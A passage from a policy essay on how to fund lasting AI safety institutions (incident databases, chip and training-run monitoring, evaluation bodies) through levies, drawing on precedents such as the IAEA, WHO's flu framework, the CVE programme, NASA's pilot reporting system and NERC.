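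Some companies have also paid late. In 2017, countries drafted a WHO decision that stressed the need for timely payment, according to Health Policy Watch's *New draft decision seeks deepen analysis pandemic flu framework*. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the framework collected $350 million in its first 15 years. That equals twelve and a half years of full payments, and the slow start explains part of the gap. Inflation has been a larger problem, because the yearly sum is still $28 million although US prices have risen by more than 40 percent since 2011.

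A company that needs samples has good reason to cooperate. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts with recipients and secured about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. But the incentive weakens as companies learn to design vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, which they can often download without asking for a sample.

WHO's members adopted a wider pandemic agreement in May 2025. It includes plans for a similar exchange for other dangerous germs, with yearly payments from manufacturers, but members left the details to an annex they had yet to negotiate. In April 2026, *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* still called the flu framework the "only functioning" global system of its kind.

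### Nuclear inspections and reluctant governments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian programmes to weapons. In the early 2020s it spent around €150 million a year on this from its regular budget, which comes from compulsory dues. The IAEA sets each country's dues by adapting the United Nations scale, which is based mainly on national income, with reductions for poorer countries. The United States pays about a quarter of the dues.

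A country's dues to the International Atomic Energy Agency don't depend on how often inspectors visit, so it can't save money by keeping them out. The United States has nuclear weapons and faces few compulsory inspections, but it pays the most because it wants to know what other countries are doing. A rich country with no frontier AI developers might pay for testing for the same reason.

From the mid-1980s until 2003, the IAEA's main contributors allowed its budget almost no growth after inflation, even as it took on inspections in former Soviet republics and difficult investigations in Iraq and North Korea. Governments based this limit on what they were willing to pay rather than on an estimate of how much inspection was enough. Finance ministries could still reasonably argue that a fixed budget forces an agency to become more efficient.

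Voluntary contributions have filled some of the gaps in the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the agency put the cost of the extra monitoring at €9.2 million a year, and in 2017 it still relied on voluntary contributions for €4 million of that. Governments could have stopped paying for nearly half of this work, which was among the most important inspection work in the world, without breaking any obligation.

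Late payment is also a recurring problem. The United States usually pays late in the calendar year because its budget year starts in October. A member that falls two years behind can lose its vote, but this threat is weak against a country with so much influence outside meetings. In 1982 the United States walked out after other members rejected Israel's credentials, and it withheld its dues until the following year. If it left for good, the other members' dues would have to rise by a third to replace the money.

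| | Oil spill funds | WHO flu framework | IAEA inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies that receive oil by sea | Manufacturers that use the flu network | Governments |
| Why they pay | National law where they receive the oil | Access to virus samples | Treaty duty |
| Penalty for not paying | Interest, and delayed compensation for the government | Strained access to the network | Loss of vote after two years |
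| If a large payer refuses | Others pay more, and its country may lose cover | WHO has less to spend, or other companies pay more | Cuts, delays or appeals for donations |

### What could make AI developers pay?

The nearest thing AI has to a shared testing body is an international network of government institutes, launched in 2024. Its members include Britain, the United States, the EU and Japan. They run joint tests, but each pays for its own staff and computing, and the network's founding statement sets no dues. At the network's first meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Part of the American share was to come through the US foreign aid agency, which the government dismantled the next year.

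The best way to make developers pay is probably to make payment a condition of access to customers. Countries could copy the oil formula and charge for AI sales within their borders, wherever the developer is based. If a joint testing body cost $50 million a year and developers sold $100 billion worth of AI in member countries, the rate would be 0.05 percent. If the United States stayed out and sales in the remaining countries were $40 billion, the rate would rise to 0.125 percent. American developers would still pay on their sales in those countries, and few would give up a market to avoid so small a charge.

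But the US government might object. Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That tax was 3 percent of revenue, many times higher than a testing levy would need to be, but even a small charge can start a dispute if it singles out American companies. A group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate than Canada was alone. A levy on revenue would also miss models that a developer gave away or used only internally.

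Controlling the supply of chips would reach some of those developers, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips. The few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them could require buyers to contribute to testing. But this would give those countries most of the power over an international body, and it would give China another reason to build its own supply. Sellers also have much less influence once the chips have arrived.

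Shared test results could attract both governments and companies. Developers might pay for one evaluation that many countries accept, even though they already have the models and so don't need testers the way vaccine makers need virus samples. If separate tests in ten countries each took $1 million of staff time, a developer would save $5 million by contributing $3 million to a joint test and spending $2 million of staff time on it. The countries would have to agree on what counts as an adequate test, and a developer would push for the easiest version.

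Governments that contributed could get detailed results, a say in which models to test first, and places for their own experts. The oil funds' rules are a useful guide to what a testing body could withhold from governments that don't pay. It could deny them a vote and early access to reports, but it should still warn them if a model can break into their hospitals' computer systems.

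## Which parts of AI safety capacity suit this kind of funding?

Incident databases suit a dedicated levy best because their work is fairly steady and a legislature can describe it in a statute. Compute monitoring could suit one almost as well, but only once a law makes companies report where their chips are and what they train on them. Evaluation bodies are the hardest to fund this way. A levy could keep a core of testers employed, but the bodies' costs change every year, and they can't buy access to a model if its developer withholds it.

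### The catalogue that almost stopped

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme numbers newly discovered software flaws so that, for example, a hospital and a security firm can tell they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

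On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its funding for the CVE vulnerability database would run out the next day. Existing entries would stay online, but no new ones would be added, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). That night CISA used an option to extend the contract by 11 months (Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025)).

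MITRE and CISA gave different reasons for the scare. A MITRE vice-president thanked CISA for having "identified incremental funding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*, which puts the agreement at $57.8 million. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem of contract administration. If Hartman was right, the catalogue came within hours of freezing even though the money was available. A levy would not fix poor contract administration, but a board that ran the catalogue itself, with its own income, would have had no contract to renew.

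Alternatives appeared almost at once. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported that a member of the programme's board had announced a nonprofit CVE Foundation to take over the work, and that Luxembourg's incident response centre had launched a decentralised numbering scheme. The EU's cybersecurity agency now has its own system too. These are useful backups. *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, is surely right that the world should not depend on one nationally funded registry. But several rival catalogues would bring back the confusion that CVE exists to prevent.

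The CVE program's funding looks safer now. In March, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that CVE had apparently moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a CVE board member, said the program had previously competed for leftover money. But MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a member of CVE's board, so outsiders can't tell how long the money lasts or what MITRE must do for it. Congress still votes on CISA's budget each year.

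Congress has considered an amendment to the yearly defence bill that would give the catalogue a basis in law. It followed what DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, called a "contracting fiasco". According to the security company runZero (2026), whose vice-president Tod Beardsley sits on the CVE board, the amendment would put CISA in charge and create a governing board of up to 15 members, whom CISA's director could remove only for cause. Money from Congress would stay available until CISA spent it, rather than expiring at a deadline, and foreign governments could contribute voluntarily. The amendment would create a special-purpose board but no levy, so Congress could still provide no money.

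On 30 June the House rejected the terms for debating the defence bill, but it passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate's version did not mention CVE when Beardsley wrote, so negotiators from the two chambers would also have to agree to keep the amendment.

An AI incident database might not get a rescue like CVE's. Security firms build products on CVE numbers and noticed within hours that the program was in danger. If the volunteers behind the AI Incident Database stopped adding entries, researchers would complain, but no hospital's software would stop working. The case for a secure income is therefore stronger for AI incident databases than for software flaw databases, even though they have less political support.

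### Why pilots report to NASA

In 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on a night approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *ASRS*, an account from about 2002, traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to this failure to share a warning.

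The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) realised that pilots would be reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to start collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA promises not to use the reports for discipline, except in cases of crimes or accidents. The FAA provides most of the money, but NASA pays the reporting system's director itself to protect the system's independence, according to NASA slides (2016). The two agencies renew their agreement every five years.

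New York's arrangements for AI lack this separation. Developers must report serious incidents to DIGIT, which belongs to the department that can fine them. That makes sense for harm that a company should have to disclose. But an engineer who switched off a safeguard by mistake, and noticed the error in time, has little reason to tell DIGIT. Developers' internal reporting systems would record some of these cases, but other developers might never hear of them, just as TWA's pilots didn't hear United's warning.

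A levy could pay for both compulsory and confidential reporting if the regulator kept the compulsory reports and passed some of the money to a separate body for the confidential ones. Neither the payers nor the regulator would then have access to the names in the confidential reports. New York would probably have to amend its act before its levy could pay for the separate body.

The aviation system also shows how a stable budget can fall behind the workload. Linda Connell, then its director, told InvestigateWest that it had been "flat-funded since 1997" while the number of reports rose sharply. About ten part-time experts read every report within three days, but staff contacted the person who filed it, summarised it and added it to the public database for only 20 percent of reports. The system had taken 25 years to collect its first 500,000 reports, and it received another 58,000 in little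 more than a year. A levy for an incident database should therefore rise with the number of reports as well as with wages.

A database of voluntary reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, even if it is well funded. NASA warns that its aviation safety reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. The reports can help identify a hazard, such as a mountain in a flight path, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many crews have nearly hit it.

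### What compute monitoring would need

Checking where a chip is can be fairly cheap. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = half the round-trip time × 200 kilometres per millisecond

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up unless they have copied the key to another machine. Nvidia developed optional location software of this kind in late 2025.

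The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location checks on advanced chips before export. As introduced, it would also make exporters report chips that had gone astray. But it contained no levy to pay for the officials who would follow up those reports, which is likely to be most of the cost. Suppose a million chips are under supervision and 0.1 percent fail to reply each month, mostly because of repairs or network faults. That would create 1,000 cases a month, and if an investigator can close 20 a month, the agency would need 50 investigators to keep up.

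The Bureau of Industry and Security has had far too few people for this. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Their middle estimate was that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The bureau's budget has grown since, but hiring and training investigators takes time.

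The bureau couldn't start charging for licences either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Congress would need to pass a new law. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to grant Nvidia and AMD licences for certain chip sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That is a bad way to fund supervision, because the government gets more money when it approves more exports. A charge on all advanced chips, wherever they went, would avoid this.

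Monitoring training runs is harder, because a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. That many chips would be hard to hide, but the data centre's owner could say they were being used to answer customers' questions or train several smaller models. To check, a supervisor would need records of how the chips were connected and used, the right to inspect those records, and a secure place to keep them.

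Monitoring large training runs would also need a lasting law that requires developers to report them. President Biden used an executive order in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A levy would have kept the monitoring staff employed, but they would have had no reports to review.

### The charge on electricity users

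The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a good precedent for monitoring technical infrastructure. Utilities founded it in 1968, after a blackout across the north-eastern United States, to write voluntary reliability rules for its members. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while a utility's alarm software was not working, and the failures spread, cutting power to about 50 million people. Congress responded in 2005 by making reliability standards compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

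NERC is a private nonprofit. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must approve its annual budget and any new standards. NERC divides the cost among the organisations that supply electricity to users, in proportion to how much they supply, and customers ultimately pay through their bills. Its budget was roughly $120 million in 2025. Spread over about 4.6 billion megawatt-hours, that is 2.6 cents per megawatt-hour, or 26 cents a year for a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours. The six regional bodies that help with enforcement together cost more than NERC does, but the household's total is still under a dollar a year.

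Much of this would also apply to compute monitoring. A data centre is a large building with a large electricity supply, and its owner can't quickly move it abroad. A supervisor could divide its yearly cost among data centres in proportion to their computing capacity, with a public regulator approving the total. This resembles the charge on computing providers that Thomas proposes, and the bill for each user would be similarly small.

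But NERC also shows how slowly a well-funded standards body can move. Its industry members vote on draft standards, and the regulator can reject a standard or order a new one but can't write one itself. After a freeze in 2011 knocked out power stations in Texas and nearby states, federal investigators recommended better protection against cold, and NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Compulsory winter standards were still not in force when a worse freeze struck in February 2021, killing 246 people in Texas by the state's own count. Letting the companies that fund NERC vote on its standards probably contributed to the delay, though Texas regulators and lawmakers had also failed to act. A similar body for AI should let developers and data centres comment on standards but not vote on them.

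### Evaluation bodies

There is no good precedent for a testing body whose subject changes as quickly as AI. The nuclear commission's hourly fees are the closest financial precedent, but reactors stay much the same for decades, so inspectors can reuse most of their methods from year to year.

AI tests become less useful over time. When researchers released GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in November 2023, GPT-4 answered about 39 percent of the hardest subset correctly. Two years later the best models were getting more than 90 percent, so the questions could no longer distinguish between strong models. Some tests fail sooner because their answers get into the training data. A testing body therefore has to keep designing tests as well as running them, and it can't know in advance how long each will last. The next model could immediately pass a test that took a year to build.

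A levy can fund competitive salaries, but a government may cap what its employees earn, regardless of where the money comes from. A special-purpose board outside the civil service could set its own pay, which may do more for recruitment than a larger budget would. Five-year contracts would also help, because a specialist who will accept less than an AI developer offers may still refuse a job that could disappear at the next budget.

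Access to models is the biggest obstacle. When American developers withheld new models from UK AISI, a levy would have paid the testers' wages but would not have got them the models. A government that wants an evaluation body to last should legally require developers to provide access before it introduces a levy, or at least in the same law.

### How the three compare

No part of AI safety capacity has all five features that the most durable boards have had: payers who could not leave, a measurable standard, fairly steady costs, a visible benefit and the legal power to act.

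| Condition | Incident databases | Compute monitoring | Evaluation bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers who cannot leave | Mostly, if the charge is on local sales | Yes for data centres, less so for chips that buyers can move | Mostly, but there are few of them and each pays a lot |
| Measurable standard | Good: size of backlog and time to publish | Good for chip locations, poor for training runs | Poor: easy to count tests, hard to judge them |
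| Steady cost | Fairly, rising with reports | Fairly, once the system exists | No |
| Visible benefit | To regular users | Hardly any to the public | Mainly when a published test finds a danger |
| Legal power to act | New York and the EU require some reports | Strong for exports, weak for training | The EU has it, Britain does not |

These ratings are judgements, and someone who expects chip designs to change radically would rate the cost of compute monitoring as less steady. Legal power is a more important condition than public awareness, because all three functions depend on information that companies would sometimes prefer to withhold, whereas Dutch households have paid for dikes they rarely think about.

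A measurable standard is the condition that evaluation bodies are least likely to meet soon. A Dutch inspector can say that a dike's chance of failing is above the permitted limit, but no tester can yet estimate a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster with nearly as much confidence. A legislature could instead require the body to test every new frontier model before release and publish how many it missed. That count would reveal a shortage of staff, but a body with poor tests could still meet the target every year.

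### Does AI change too fast for institutions built to last?

Critics of a permanent levy can point to the CVE programme. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials warned lawmakers that rigid rules could limit the programme's ability to adapt. The amendment asks for a ten-year modernisation plan, but Beardsley notes that AI tools are already finding flaws in numbers that strain the programme, and ten years is far too long to wait for a solution. A statute that listed today's AI tests could do similar damage by paying staff to run them long after they had stopped being informative.

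A body funded by a levy may also defend the methods its staff have built their careers on, since its income will arrive whether or not those methods still work. A yearly budget at least gives someone a chance to ask whether they do. And if the most dangerous period is the next two or three years, a levy that takes that long to design will come too late.

The usual reply is that steady funding lets a body change its methods. Rebuilding a database or inventing a new test costs money for a year or two before it produces anything, and managers who don't know whether their contract will be renewed tend to put such work off. One person close to CVE told CSO Online that, with the funding scare over, it was time to "ask the hard questions" about modernisation and performance. CISA has since published a plan to improve the catalogue's data. Outside experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did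 not address software identifiers and CISA had not released its baseline figures (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

The reply is only half right, because steady money makes adaptation possible but a body also needs some pressure to change. The Orleans Levee Board had steady money and still left a broken floodgate open. The aviation system had steady money that didn't grow, and it coped by processing most reports less thoroughly.

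Much of the disagreement goes away if the statute makes permanent the duty to test frontier models, the power to get access to them and the way of calculating the levy, but lets the body choose its tests and has outside experts review them every two or three years. Dutch law works roughly like this. The boards' duty has lasted for centuries, while the standards for dikes changed completely in 2017. The argument about urgency is harder to answer. It is a good reason to start with ordinary appropriations, as Britain did, but not to rely on them permanently.

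### Where other money fits better

General taxation suits work that protects the whole country or depends on state secrets better than a levy does. Catching chip smugglers is law enforcement, and governments don't usually ask honest importers to pay for customs investigations. Testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, and the people who have it already work for the government. Taxes should also fund the early years of any new body, before anyone knows what its work costs.

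CISA has argued that CVE should remain free, vendor-neutral and out of private hands, SecurityWeek reported. CISA funds CVE, so it has an interest in taking this position. But a catalogue of product flaws does need to be independent of the companies that make the products, and a levy on those companies would raise a suspicion of capture that general taxation avoids. For AI incidents, this risk seems manageable if developers have no say over what the editors publish.

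It makes sense for a company to pay directly for checks that concern only its own conduct. A developer can pay for the yearly audit of its safety plan or for securing its servers, so long as someone else assigns the auditor and rechecks part of the work. Funding these checks through a public levy would make careful developers pay for the extra hours of checking that careless ones require.

Donations suit work that nobody has yet shown to be useful, and questions that a government would rather not ask. Donor funding let METR develop its measurements without first persuading a legislature that they mattered. Donors can also pay for studies of how well the official testers do their job, which neither the testers nor the developers have much reason to fund. But donors are poorly suited to paying the same editors to check the same kind of report for 30 years, and they usually say so when they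 describe a grant as start-up money.
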